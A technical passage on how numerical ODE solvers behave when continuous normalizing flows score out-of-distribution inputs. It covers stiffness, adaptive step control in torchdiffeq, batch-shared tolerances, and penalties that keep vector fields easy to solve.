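| Euler | 2 | 0.040 | 26 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 2.79 | 0.056 | 72 |
| dopri5 | 3.31 | 0.066 | 96 |

The higher-order methods allow somewhat longer steps than Euler's method, but they call the network several times per step, so they need more calls just to stay stable. A stable answer can still be inaccurate. For example, Euler's method with 26 steps ends at 0.12 instead of practically zero.

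In a neural vector field, the eigenvalues of the field's Jacobian at the current point take the place of λ. A single strongly contracting direction limits the step size for all D coordinates, even when the path hardly moves in that direction. Complex eigenvalues mean the field rotates. A pure rotation at rate ω should keep a point's distance from the centre constant, but each Euler step multiplies that distance by √(1 + h²ω²), so the path spirals outwards however short the steps are. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta avoids this if hω stays below about 2.83. Because the Jacobian changes along the path, all these limits are a guide to stability but don't guarantee it.

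### Implicit solvers and their cost

Backward Euler, the simplest implicit method, uses the slope at the end of the step. For the test equation this gives

$$z_{n+1} = z_n + h\lambda z_{n+1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z_{n+1} = \frac{z_n}{1 - h\lambda}$$

With λ = −50 and h = 0.1, each step divides z by 6, and ten steps reduce it to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Each step shrinks z for any negative λ and any step length, so stability no longer limits the step length.

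An implicit step is hard to compute because the new value appears on both sides of its equation. *Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations* (Berry, Handley and colleagues, 2026) explains that implicit methods gain stability but must solve a system of equations at each step. For a neural vector field, this system has D nonlinear equations. Newton's method solves it through repeated linear systems with a D×D Jacobian, which has 9.4 million entries for a small colour image. Berry and colleagues' implicit solver for graphics processors ran over 700 times faster than existing software on a standard stiff problem, but they designed it for equations with fewer than about 200 dimensions, which might suit flows on tabular data. Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) considered their model restricted to non-stiff equations because stiff solvers call the network many more times to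 reach the same error.

Ready-made implicit solvers have their own weaknesses. The PyTorch library *torchdiffeq* (Chen, 2021) includes several fixed-step implicit methods, which do not adjust the step size to the error. Its implicit Adams method runs at most four iterations per step. If they don't converge, it warns that the solution may be incorrect and continues. The library can also call SciPy's solvers, but it first flattens the whole batch into one vector, so a thousand small images become one system with three million unknowns.

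Implicit methods can also shrink a state that the exact flow expands. With λ = +50 and the same step of 0.1, the exact solution grows 148-fold per step, but backward Euler multiplies z by 1/(1 − 5) = −0.25. If an OOD input starts at 1, the exact flow in the scoring direction carries it to 5 × 10²¹ over ten steps, while backward Euler puts it at about 10⁻⁶, almost exactly at the most probable point of the base distribution. The computed log-density is then about 49, while the exact value is about −10⁴³. Shorter steps remove the error, but a user who chose the method because it allows long steps may not shorten them.

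### What each kind of solver returns on a difficult input

A fixed-step solver always finishes after the same number of network calls. It doesn't estimate its error, so it returns a result however inaccurate that result is. On the test equation with λ = −50 and steps of 0.1, fourth-order Runge–Kutta multiplies z by 13.7 at each step and ends at 2.3 × 10¹¹, which is worse than the million Euler's method gives. A check for NaN doesn't catch this error because the number is finite. The error makes a harmless input look extremely anomalous, whereas Euler's method made one input look too probable in the cubic example.

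An adaptive solver shortens its steps until they are stable, so its number of function evaluations (NFE) grows in proportion to the decay rate. Based on the stability limit in the table, dopri5 needs about 1,800 evaluations for a rate of 1,000 and 1.8 million for a rate of one million. In practice, torchdiffeq's step limit doesn't end the solve early, because the default is more than two billion steps.

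| Solver | Stiff input with a well-behaved exact path | Input whose exact path escapes to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, fixed steps | Finishes on budget; the value may be wrong, infinite or NaN | Finishes on budget, sometimes with a finite value |
| Explicit, adaptive | Usually right to within the tolerance, with a much higher NFE | Usually stops with step-size underflow |
| Implicit, fixed steps | Stays stable, with more work per step | May return an ordinary-looking value |

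Published settings do not always make clear which kind of error control applied. *Towards foundational LiDAR world models with efficient latent flow matching* (2025) reports likelihoods computed using an Euler solver with a step size of 0.02 and absolute and relative tolerances of 10⁻⁵. An ordinary fixed-step Euler solver does not use those tolerances. The solver library torchdyn prints a warning about this, and torchdiffeq ignores them. Euler steps of 0.02 are stable for decay rates up to 100, and the method gives no warning when an input produces a higher rate.

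### How torchdiffeq accepts or rejects a step

The default solver in torchdiffeq, dopri5, treats everything it integrates as one list of numbers y and handles each proposed step as follows.

1. It computes the new values, along with an error estimate e_i for each number in the list.
2. It divides each estimate by a tolerance that depends on that number's size before and after the step:

$$\tau_i = \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot\max\left(|y_i^{\text{old}}|, |y_i^{\text{new}}|\right)$$

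3. It takes the root mean square of all the quotients, which gives one error ratio for the step.
4. If the ratio is at most 1, it accepts the step. Otherwise it discards the new values and tries again from the old ones.
5. It multiplies the step length by 0.9 divided by the fifth root of the ratio. The step can grow at most tenfold and shrink at most to a fifth, and it never shrinks after a success.

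If the estimated error is 32 times the tolerance, the solver retries with 0.45 times the step. It gets this factor by dividing a safety factor of 0.9 by 2, the fifth root of 32. The default relative tolerance (rtol) is 10⁻⁷ and the default absolute tolerance (atol) is 10⁻⁹, but many papers on continuous flows set both to 10⁻⁵.

The relative tolerance lets the solver accept larger errors as the state grows. With the absolute and relative tolerances both at 10⁻⁵, the solver accepts an estimated error per step of up to 0.00002 for a coordinate of size 1, about 0.01 for size 1,000, and about 10 for size one million. An error of 0.01 at z = 1,000 shifts the Gaussian log-density by about 10, but the log-density there is about −500,000, so a detector flags the input either way. The larger errors could do more harm on a path that goes far out and returns, because the final score is then an ordinary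 number that they may have affected.

The tolerance limits only the estimated error of each step, not the total error. Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2021), in *ResNet After All?*, warn that this estimate can severely understate the true error if the vector field is not smooth enough. Fields built from ReLU units have kinks, and Chen recommends smooth activation functions such as softplus instead.

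### When the step size underflows

Step-size underflow occurs when the step becomes so small that adding it to the current time leaves the time unchanged, because a computer stores time with limited precision. The solver then can't advance, and torchdiffeq raises an error that ends the whole solve. Starting from a step of 0.1 at time 0.5, this can happen after only 22 consecutive rejections with the maximum reduction, which take about 130 network calls.

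Chen's FAQ for the library attributes underflow to stiffness, meaning that the equation acts "too erratic in a region", but the stability limits suggest that ordinary stiffness is seldom enough. In double precision, underflow requires the step to fall to around 10⁻¹⁶, and dopri5 with such steps is stable up to decay rates of about 3 × 10¹⁶. A path that escapes to infinity is a more natural cause, because the required step shrinks towards zero as the escape approaches. Storing time in single precision, which the library allows for speed, makes underflow possible at decay rates of around 50 million.

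NaN values also cause this error. If the network returns a single NaN, the error ratio and the next step length become NaN, so the check that time has advanced fails with the message "underflow in dt nan". A user of torchcde, a related library for models driven by time series, got this message during training and asked for help in the thread *Consider opening a GH discussions*. The maintainer named stiffness and NaN values as the two main possibilities. The user found that the model's hidden state was diverging. Replacing the activation functions did not fully fix the problem, but normalising the input data did. This is one anecdote about a different kind of model, but it shows that the scale of the inputs alone can determine whether a solve succeeds.

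In another thread, *underflow in dt nan*, huanranchen (2023) asked for a lower bound on the step size. Chen pointed to an option that sets one and added that a less stiff equation might be worth considering. The error message disappeared with a minimum step of 0.01, but the thread contains no check of the resulting values. The solver cannot shorten a step below this minimum even when the estimated error is too large, so in difficult regions it behaves like a fixed-step solver.

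When Driscoll and Braun's textbook code in *Adaptive Runge–Kutta* detects underflow, it prints a warning and returns the part of the path computed so far instead of stopping with an error. A detector that ignored the warning would evaluate the base density at a point partway through the flow.

### Inputs in one batch share a tolerance

Detectors usually score many inputs at once. For a batch of 1,000 inputs, torchdiffeq solves one large equation with a single step size, and the average in step 3 runs over all of them. Write r_i for the error ratio that input i would have on its own. The solver accepts a step if

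$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} r_i^2}\ \le\ 1$$

If 999 inputs have negligible errors, the last one's error can be √1000, or about 32, times its tolerance and the solver still accepts the step. In practice the other inputs have some error too. The factor 0.9 in the step-size rule corresponds to a target ratio of error to tolerance of about 0.59. If the 999 familiar inputs are at that level, the outlier's error can still be about 25 times its tolerance.

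The same averaging happens across the coordinates of each input, so a single coordinate of one 3,072-dimensional image in this batch could exceed its tolerance about 1,750-fold if all other errors were negligible. The accumulated trace ℓ is somewhat better protected if the program passes it to torchdiffeq as a separate part of the state, because the library then averages the coordinate errors and trace errors separately and uses the larger average. An error in one input's trace is then diluted by the other 999 traces but not by the pixels.

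A bad enough outlier makes an adaptive solver reject steps, and every input in the batch then takes the shorter steps. If the outlier needs 2,000 network calls and the others would need 100, all of them go through 2,000. An input that produces NaN stops the solve for the entire batch, because a single NaN makes the batch's average error NaN. Fixed-step solvers do not couple inputs this way.

When a solver handles a batch jointly, an input's score can depend on which other inputs share the batch. Lienen and Günnemann (2022) point out this effect in *torchode* and suspect that someone could construct a batch that maximises the error of a chosen member. In their tests on the Van der Pol oscillator, a classic equation whose stiffness varies over each cycle, joint solvers needed up to four times as many steps as solvers that treated each oscillator separately. They saw only a small effect for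 a continuous flow based on FFJORD, probably because its stiffness varied little from input to input. Stiffness could vary much more in a batch that mixes familiar and OOD inputs, but they did not test this.

The solver torchode keeps a separate step size and acceptance decision for each input, which protects each input's accuracy. In an example from its documentation, 16 random inputs to a small untrained network needed between 5 and 8 steps each. The recorded number of network calls was 50 for every input, because the network keeps running on the full batch until the slowest input has finished. Difficult inputs can therefore be identified from the steps per input but not from the number of calls. The JAX library diffrax also steps inputs separately, but Berry and colleagues note that its loop likewise runs until the slowest input is done, so one difficult input delays the whole batch in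 either solver.

Users of torchdiffeq can get similar protection without changing libraries, since it accepts a custom error norm. A norm that takes the largest error ratio of any input, instead of the average, prevents small errors on other inputs from masking a large error on an outlier. However, even moderately difficult inputs then slow down the whole batch.

### How tight does the tolerance need to be?

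A probability density must integrate to one. Grathwohl and colleagues used this to measure solver error in a model of two-dimensional data. They computed the density on a very fine grid and summed the probability at a range of tolerances, keeping the absolute and relative tolerances equal. The deviation from one was of the same order as the tolerance. During training, they found that the error stopped being negligible at tolerances above 10⁻⁵, so they used 10⁻⁵ for most experiments. For tabular data they chose an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and a relative one of 10⁻⁶. They warn that very small tolerances run into the limits of machine precision.

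The computed density may not integrate to one because the solver adds up the trace separately and never computes the determinant of the map it applies. In the earlier Gaussian example, a single Euler step maps x to 0.307x, but the solver records a log-density change of ln 2, which is the correct change for a map from x to 0.5x. The computed density therefore integrates to 0.5/0.307 = 1.63. Four Euler steps give 1.07, ten give 1.03, and one fourth-order Runge–Kutta step gives 0.998.

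With Euler's method, a step that changes lengths in some direction by a factor of 1 + u enters the score as a factor of e^u, which is never smaller than 1 + u. The total probability therefore comes out above one whether the flow contracts or expands, as long as the Jacobian has real eigenvalues and the steps are short enough to keep 1 + u positive.

*Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) reports an error in the same direction for a flow matching model that predicts functions from a few observed points. In its comparison of solvers, Euler's method overestimates the likelihood, while all the others give very similar values. With the midpoint method, which calls the network twice per step, the likelihood levels off after 60 steps. The comparison uses synthetic benchmark data, so the size of the error on OOD inputs is still unknown.

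The grid test can't answer that question either, since OOD inputs contribute almost nothing to the total. If a region holds a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the solver overstates the density there tenfold, the total changes by 9 × 10⁻⁸, far below the errors the test can resolve at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. The test is also impractical for images, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension.

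Some models try to avoid the long solve by using only a few steps, and *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) analyses an estimator of their log-density. The derivatives of the model's own log-density are intractable, so the estimator uses those of the ideal probability path. Its error at a given point therefore depends partly on how far the learned velocity is from the ideal one, and shorter steps don't reduce that part of the error. The analysis covers the mean-square error, which can be small even if the error on rare inputs is large.

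### Should a failing solve get a looser tolerance?

There is conflicting advice on how to handle underflow. Chen's FAQ first recommends preventing it with well-behaved activation functions and weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. Its other options are to accept a larger error by raising the tolerances or to switch to a fixed-step solver.

In *How to Train Your Neural ODE*, Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) report that they could not train the standard FFJORD model on ImageNet64, a large set of photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels, because the solver's step size underflowed. They argue against raising the tolerance to fix this, because it would bias the log-likelihood on the validation data. They also found that less accurate solvers made FFJORD's training unstable. However, when they added penalties that keep the vector field regular, a fixed-step Runge–Kutta solver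 with a step size of 0.25 was enough to train on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They still used the adaptive solver for evaluation.

The FAQ helps users whose program has crashed, and for many neural ODEs a slightly less accurate output does no harm, but Finlay and colleagues need the likelihood to be right. Their objection is even stronger for a detector than for validation averages, because solver error can change how the inputs rank, as it did in the cubic example.

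Neither option helps if the exact path escapes to infinity. For the cubic field with its sign flipped, dz/ds = z³, the exact path from x = 1 reaches infinity halfway through the solve, but ten Euler steps return about 1.8 × 10¹⁰. The fixed-step solver has returned a meaningless number instead of an error message. A fixed-step solver is still useful for diagnosis, as the maintainer in the torchcde thread suggests. If the values look unreasonable even with a small fixed step, the problem is probably in the equation.

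### Models that depend on their training solver

So far the vector field was fixed and only the solver changed. If the solver runs during training, the field can also adapt to the solver's errors. Ott and colleagues tested this on neural ODE classifiers, which evolve an input under a differential equation and classify the end point. They trained models on points on concentric spheres, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Euler's method and fourth-order Runge–Kutta at many step sizes, and adaptive solvers at many tolerances. They then tested each model with its training solver and with more accurate ones.

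When models were tested with the solver used in training, their accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size. But models trained with coarse steps lost much of their accuracy when tested with a more accurate solver. This drop disappeared when the training step size or tolerance was below a critical value. Ott and colleagues conclude that a model trained with steps that are too coarse no longer represents a differential equation and is instead an ordinary layered network made of the solver's steps.

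Ott and colleagues describe two ways a trained classifier can come to depend on its solver's errors. In a field that doesn't change with time, exact paths cannot cross, but long Euler steps can jump over one another, and the trained classifiers used these crossings to separate the classes. Small errors can also add up in a consistent direction without any crossing. They show this with four points in a rotating field. Euler's method with a step size of 10⁻²·⁵ leaves the points where a straight line can separate them by class, but with steps ten times shorter it does not.

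To find a suitable step size, an algorithm checks every 50 training iterations whether a more accurate solver gives a similar accuracy on the current batch. If the two accuracies differ by more than ten percentage points, the algorithm halves the step. Otherwise, it lengthens the step by 10%. On CIFAR-10, this gave 55.0% accuracy with an average of 21.9 network calls, about the same as a search over many fixed step sizes.

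These models were classifiers, so extending the result to density models is an inference. Maximum likelihood training seems open to the same problem because computing the loss requires running the solver. Training could raise the computed likelihood by increasing the surplus probability that a coarse Euler solver creates, without fitting the data any better. Grathwohl and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a loose solver tolerance biases the training objective. Flow matching avoids this danger because its training never runs the solver.

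Solver steps must also be short enough for the model's density to be valid. Ehrhardt, Gottschalk and Riedlinger (2025), in *Numerical and Statistical Analysis of NeuralODE with Runge-Kutta Time Integration*, study continuous flows trained by maximum likelihood with a second-order Runge–Kutta solver. Each numerical step must be an invertible map for the change-of-variables formula to hold, and they prove that sufficiently short steps are invertible. For Euler's method, it is enough that the step length times the field's Lipschitz constant stays below 1, so if the constant is 50, steps shorter than 0.02 are short enough. The paper's proof assumes a bounded domain that no path leaves, so it does not cover inputs from outside that domain.

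A step size that works for one set of inputs can fail for another. Ott and colleagues built a smooth-looking field in which Euler trajectories crossed with steps of length 1/2 but not with steps of length 1 or 1/32. When they added starting points from another part of the plane, trajectories also crossed with steps of length 1. Agreement between two solvers on validation data is therefore good evidence about similar inputs, but an OOD input may start in a region where the same steps are too long.

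## Does longer training make the instability worse, and what restrains it?

A continuous flow may become harder to solve numerically as it trains. Several groups have found that the solver needs more computation as training proceeds, but they measured this only on data like the training set. None of them measured OOD inputs throughout training, so it is an inference that these inputs also become harder to score.

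### The rise in solver cost

Grathwohl and colleagues tracked the NFE in models that combine FFJORD with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code. The NFE rose during training and settled at about the same value regardless of how many dimensions the code had. They argue that the NFE depends on how difficult it is to transform the data distribution into the base distribution. If the data already follow a standard Gaussian, the best vector field is zero in any number of dimensions, and the solver needs very few evaluations. They warn that the NFE can become prohibitively large.

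In *Jacobian norm regularisation and conditioning in neural ordinary differential equations*, Josias and Brink (2022) saw the same rise in a small classifier that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They did not determine the cause but suggested that it might be stiffness.

Finlay and colleagues linked the rise in the number of function evaluations (NFE) to the Jacobian of the vector field. When they trained a standard FFJORD model on CIFAR-10, the NFE correlated strongly with the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When they trained on MNIST with a fixed-step solver and no penalty on the field, training failed after just under 50 epochs, when the Jacobian norm grew large.

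Standard FFJORD failed on ImageNet64 because of step-size underflow, but the same type of model trained successfully with two penalties on the vector field. Training took 64 hours on four GPUs, and the model reached 3.83 bits per dimension. A solvable equation could therefore fit the data, but training without the penalties had led to one that the solver could not handle.

A steep field can also upset the training procedure itself. Okamoto, Takeuchi and Sakemi (2025), in *Learning the Simplest Neural ODE*, analyse the field f(z) = a·z, trained to match the end points of a target field a\*·z after time T. If the starting points have variance σ², the loss is

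$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(e^{aT} - e^{a^*T}\right)^2$$

This loss has curvature σ²T²e^(2a\*T) at its minimum, and gradient descent is stable there only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. With σ = T = 1, the limit is 0.27 for a\* = 1 and 0.00009 for a\* = 5. A learning rate that works while the flow expands gently can therefore be far too large once the expansion is strong.

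### Why fitting the data makes the field steeper

The likelihood depends on where each path ends and how much trace it accumulates, and many vector fields give the same values for both. Okamoto and colleagues note that even a complete map from starting points to end points does not determine the field. Suppose the data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. The zero field fits them perfectly, and so does a field that rotates every point about the origin at a rate ω, because rotation leaves the Gaussian unchanged and its trace is zero. At ω = 100, fourth-order Runge–Kutta needs at least 36 steps, or 144 network calls, to stay stable over a time of 1. The loss is the same for every ω, so minimizing it does not keep the rotation slow.

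Some data do force the field to be steep. Suppose one-dimensional data form two equal clusters centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. A flow in one dimension preserves the order of points, so the base point 0 has to land midway between the clusters. Around that point, the flow must stretch space by the ratio of the base density to the data density. A flow that lasts for a time of 1 can stretch distances by at most e^L, as Grönwall's inequality showed, so its Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

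$$L \ \ge\ \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(0)}{p(0)} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma$$

| Standard deviation of each cluster | Stretch at the midpoint | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54,000 | 10.9 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 47.7 |
| 0.05 | 4 × 10⁸⁵ | 197 |

A model that has learned only the rough shape of the clusters can have a smooth vector field. As it learns their true width, the field has to become steeper in the gap between them, where there are no data. This steep field stretches the gap during sampling. Scoring runs the flow in reverse and contracts the gap instead, which makes the equation stiff for inputs that lie there.

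Maximum likelihood training gains little from removing the last of the probability from the gap between clusters. If a model of the clusters with σ = 0.1 leaves 0.1% of its probability spread across the gap, its average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.001, and the bound from the midpoint drops from 47.7 to about 6. Each further tenfold reduction in the leftover probability adds 2.3 to the bound but improves the likelihood by less and less. This may help explain why the NFE levelled off in Grathwohl and colleagues' models. They also found that FFJORD could model separated clusters in two dimensions, while Glow had trouble with the regions of low probability between them. FFJORD's better fit suggests that continuous flows do learn steep fields in such gaps.

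### Flow matching and the pursuit of straight paths

Flow matching never runs the solver during training, so there is no rising NFE to serve as a warning. The field can still get steeper. A training set is a finite collection of points, and the exact minimiser of the flow-matching loss carries noise to precisely those points. For a training set with just two points, −1 and 1, this ideal field is

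$$f(x,t) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(tx/(1-t)^2\big) - x}{1-t}$$

The tanh term is the average of the two data points, weighted by how likely each is to have produced x. The slope at the midpoint x = 0 grows quickly as t approaches the data end:

| Time t | Slope of the ideal field at the midpoint | Share of training draws within 0.05 of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 1 in 110 |
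| 0.8 | 95 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.9 | 890 | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

A run with 10,000 draws will probably never produce a point near the midpoint around t = 0.8, whereas one with 100 million draws will produce many hundreds. With longer training, the network can therefore learn a slope there that it would smooth over in a short run. At t = 0.9 no realistic run produces such a point, so the slope depends on how the network interpolates.

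In the scoring direction, the ideal field pushes every input in the gap towards the midpoint, where the field's slope becomes a contraction rate. A solve with 32 Euler steps is stable only for rates up to 64, so it could become unstable where longer training makes the field steeper. This calculation describes the field that minimizes the loss, and nobody has measured whether trained image models follow it.

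Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Flow Matching via Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Reconstructions* that pursuing straight paths can make the field stiff or even discontinuous. Many flow-matching methods pair each noise point with a nearby data point to make the paths straighter. In the two-point example, this pairing sends all positive noise to 1 and all negative noise to −1. At t = 0 the velocity therefore jumps from −1 just left of the origin to 1 just right of it, so the field has no finite Lipschitz constant there.

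They also bound the average error of a generated sample. For an Euler solver with steps of length τ, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon_N| \le e^{L}\,\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon_0| + \frac{M\tau + 2\delta}{2L}\left(e^{L}-1\right)$$

where ε₀ is the error at the start, δ bounds the average error of the learned velocity, M bounds the acceleration along the true paths, and L is the true field's Lipschitz constant. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the steps are so short that the term with τ vanishes. The velocity error then contributes at most 0.29 to the final error if L = 5 and at most 22 if L = 10. This is a worst case, and it concerns generation from ordinary noise rather than scoring of OOD inputs.

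In a toy experiment with several target clusters, the error was largest along the boundaries between the regions of noise that flow to different clusters. Li and colleagues say that random variation between training batches and early stopping smooth the field in practice, but also cause underfitting, which can greatly reduce performance. In their simulated kitchen, a flow-matching robot controller succeeded 38% of the time after a third of its training and 74% after all of it. The experiment did not measure stiffness, so it does not show that the longer-trained field was harder to solve.

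### Does the trouble reach OOD inputs?

Longer training may also increase the computation needed for OOD inputs. If training enlarges the network's weights, the upper bound on the field's Lipschitz constant rises, and that bound applies to every input. In a ReLU network, larger weights can also make the field steeper far from the data. But the field does not necessarily get steeper at a given OOD input when the bound rises. Training may also steepen the field in one gap between clusters and leave the surrounding space almost unchanged.

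Scoring the same OOD inputs with copies of a model saved at different epochs would show whether longer training makes the instability worse. An experimenter could compare each copy's NFE, number of failed solves and change in score when the tolerance tightens.

The closest evidence on OOD inputs comes from a layered flow and concerns the ranking of likelihoods rather than the solver. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a Glow model on features, the internal activations of a pretrained image classifier. One epoch was enough for strong detection of inputs very different from the training data. With ImageNet photographs as training data and a texture dataset as OOD inputs, the AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.904 for the best competing method.

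More training made OOD detection worse. One flow had an AUROC of 0.961 at epoch 0 and 0.844 at epoch 999. The likelihood of the training, validation and OOD features all rose during training. Overfitting pulled the training features away from the validation features, and the validation features became harder to tell apart from the OOD ones. The AUROC peaks long before the validation loss starts to rise, so stopping at that rise does not solve the problem. The best stopping point also depends on the OOD dataset, which a detector's designer usually doesn't know in advance, so Cook and colleagues trained for one epoch throughout.

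Training for one epoch did not work equally well on every kind of OOD input. On iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, the same ImageNet detector reached an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.964 for the best competitor. Short training also accounts for only part of the result, because Cook and colleagues scaled all feature vectors to the same length, which raised the AUROC on textures from 0.870 to 0.982. The likelihoods stayed ordinary and finite when performance declined with longer training. Longer training can therefore harm a detector without any numerical failure, but this result is not evidence about stiffness.

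### Penalties along the training paths

Finlay and colleagues start from the acceleration of a point as it moves along its path:

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(z(t),t) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\,f + \frac{\partial f}{\partial t}$$

If the acceleration is zero, the path is a straight line at constant speed and even one Euler step follows it exactly. They add two penalties to the negative log-likelihood of each training example:

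$$-\log p(x) + \lambda_K \int_0^1 \|f(z(t),t)\|^2\,dt + \lambda_J \int_0^1 \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z(t),t)\right\|_F^2 dt$$

The first integral is the kinetic energy of the path. Moving 2 units at constant speed gives a value of 4, while waiting for half the time and then moving at double speed gives 8, so this penalty is smaller for short, even motion. The second integral is large when the field changes sharply around the path. Hutchinson's estimator already computes the row vector εᵀ(∂f/∂z), whose squared length is an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm, so the Jacobian penalty adds almost no computation.

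With both penalty coefficients set to 0.01, training time on MNIST fell from 68.5 to 24.4 hours, while bits per dimension stayed at 0.97. On CIFAR-10, training time fell from 91.3 to 31.8 hours, while bits per dimension worsened from 3.36 to 3.38. Either penalty alone limited the Jacobian norm on MNIST, though the Jacobian penalty was more effective.

Kelly, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Learning differential equations that are easy to solve*, penalise the quantity that limits an adaptive solver's steps more directly. For a solver of order m, the step length is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the path's m-th time derivative. Their penalty is

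$$\lambda \int_0^1 \left\|\frac{d^K z(t)}{dt^K}\right\|^2 dt$$

Setting K = 2 penalises the acceleration itself. With K = 3, a path can curve like a parabola without any penalty. The paper suggests matching K to the order of the solver but found little benefit above 3. It compared the methods on a density model of MNIST, always using an adaptive solver for the final evaluation:

| Penalty | Solver steps in training | Training hours | Bits per dimension | NFE at evaluation |
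|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 fixed | – | diverged | – |
| None | adaptive | 35.8 | 1.033 | 149 |
| Kinetic and Jacobian | 5 fixed | – | diverged | – |
| Kinetic and Jacobian | 8 fixed | 11.1 | 1.048 | 97 |
| Kinetic and Jacobian | adaptive | 22.9 | 1.049 | 104 |
| Higher derivative | 5 fixed | 20.3 | 1.077 | 98 |
| Higher derivative | 8 fixed | 27.1 | 1.046 | 98 |
| Higher derivative | adaptive | 54.7 | 1.039 | 92 |

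When training uses an adaptive solver, the higher-derivative penalty produces the model that takes the least computation to evaluate, but training with it takes the longest. Training with the kinetic and Jacobian penalties is much faster because they reuse terms that FFJORD already computes.

Jacobian penalties also have drawbacks. Josias and Brink tried three on their classifier: the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm (the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any direction) and the condition number (the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest). All three lowered the NFE, but the two norm penalties reduced accuracy. The norm penalties also raised the average condition number from 5 without a penalty to 27 (Frobenius) and 46 (spectral), although these averages varied widely between runs. The condition-number penalty kept the average at 6 and made the classifier more robust to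 noise. On its own, however, it cannot rule out stiffness, because a field that contracts at a rate of 1,000 in every direction has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible.

*Reliable likelihoods for out-of-distribution data from continuous-time normalising flows* (2024), a thesis from Stellenbosch University, concludes that the benefits of Jacobian penalties do not outweigh the time spent simulating paths, and uses flow matching instead. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration* (2026) still applies such penalties to models that must stay accurate over long simulations. Ghosh, Behl and colleagues, in *STEER*, instead restrain the field by choosing the end time of the ODE at random during training.

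All these methods act on the paths of training examples. Finlay and colleagues acknowledge that the kinetic term makes paths straight only for data seen in training, and warn that the map may be irregular on perturbed or off-distribution images. They add the Jacobian penalty partly for this reason. A small Jacobian on a path keeps velocities just beside it similar to those on it, so the penalty affects the field slightly beyond the training paths but cannot control it far from them.

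A one-dimensional example shows that such penalties don't guarantee stability far from the training data. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian and the field in the scoring direction is zero for |z| ≤ 5 and −sign(z)(|z| − 5)³ beyond that. Only about one Gaussian draw in 1.7 million falls outside this range, so for an ordinary training set the kinetic, Jacobian and higher-derivative penalties are all exactly zero, and the training data have the same likelihood as under the zero field. Yet with Euler steps of 0.05, an input of 15 goes to −35, then to 1,315, then to about −112 million, and soon overflows.

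Kelly and colleagues checked whether their penalty makes the ODE easy to solve only on the training examples. On MNIST classification, the average solve time was nearly identical for training and held-out images. The benefit therefore isn't limited to the training images, but the held-out images were also handwritten digits, and neither paper reports the NFE on OOD inputs.

### Restraints on the weights

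The network uses the same weights for every input, so a limit on the weights also applies far from the data. Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix W by its largest stretch factor:

$$\bar{W} = \frac{W}{\sigma_{\max}(W)}$$

Each normalised layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1. With activation functions such as tanh or softplus, whose slopes never exceed 1, the whole vector field has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Weight decay sets no fixed limit, but it usually keeps the product of the layers' stretch factors smaller.

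Grathwohl and colleagues report, without giving figures, that both methods reduce the NFE but tend to hurt performance slightly. They also found that a small amount of weight decay was enough to keep their equations non-stiff, though again on the data they trained on.

The bound on stretching explains the loss of performance. With L = 1, a flow of duration 1 can stretch distances by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The earlier example of a direction with standard deviation 0.01 needs a factor of 100, which requires L to be at least 4.6. Chaining several flows allows more stretching. Finlay and colleagues' MNIST model has ten pieces, each of duration 1, so even with L = 1 in every piece it could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 22,000. The designer has to choose a limit loose enough for the data but tight enough to be useful on OOD inputs.

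*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) looks for the smallest change to a network's weight matrices that enforces a chosen stability bound. This gives explicit control over the Lipschitz constant, and the paper reports better robustness with competitive accuracy on classification benchmarks. In a density model, even a small change to the weights would alter every likelihood, so the detector would need a new threshold.

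Westny and colleagues restrain the weights only at the start of training. Westny, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability-Informed Initialization of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, approximate the Jacobian at the origin by the product of the weight matrices:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} \approx \kappa^{n}\, W_n W_{n-1} \cdots W_1$$

Here n is the number of layers and κ is the slope of the activation function at zero. The procedure draws random eigenvalues with negative real parts, keeps those for which the solver is stable at the chosen step size, and builds weight matrices whose product has those eigenvalues. Random orthogonal matrices spread the values across each layer without changing the product's eigenvalues.

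On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the network receives one pixel at a time, accuracy rose from 67.6% with the default initialization to 73.3%. The error in forecasting air quality fell from 0.57 to 0.22. In another experiment, 400 models were trained with each of three fixed-step solvers on systems too fast for the solver to handle stably. The eigenvalues of the learned models stayed inside the solver's stability region, which suggests that training with a fixed-step solver can restrain stiffness near the origin.

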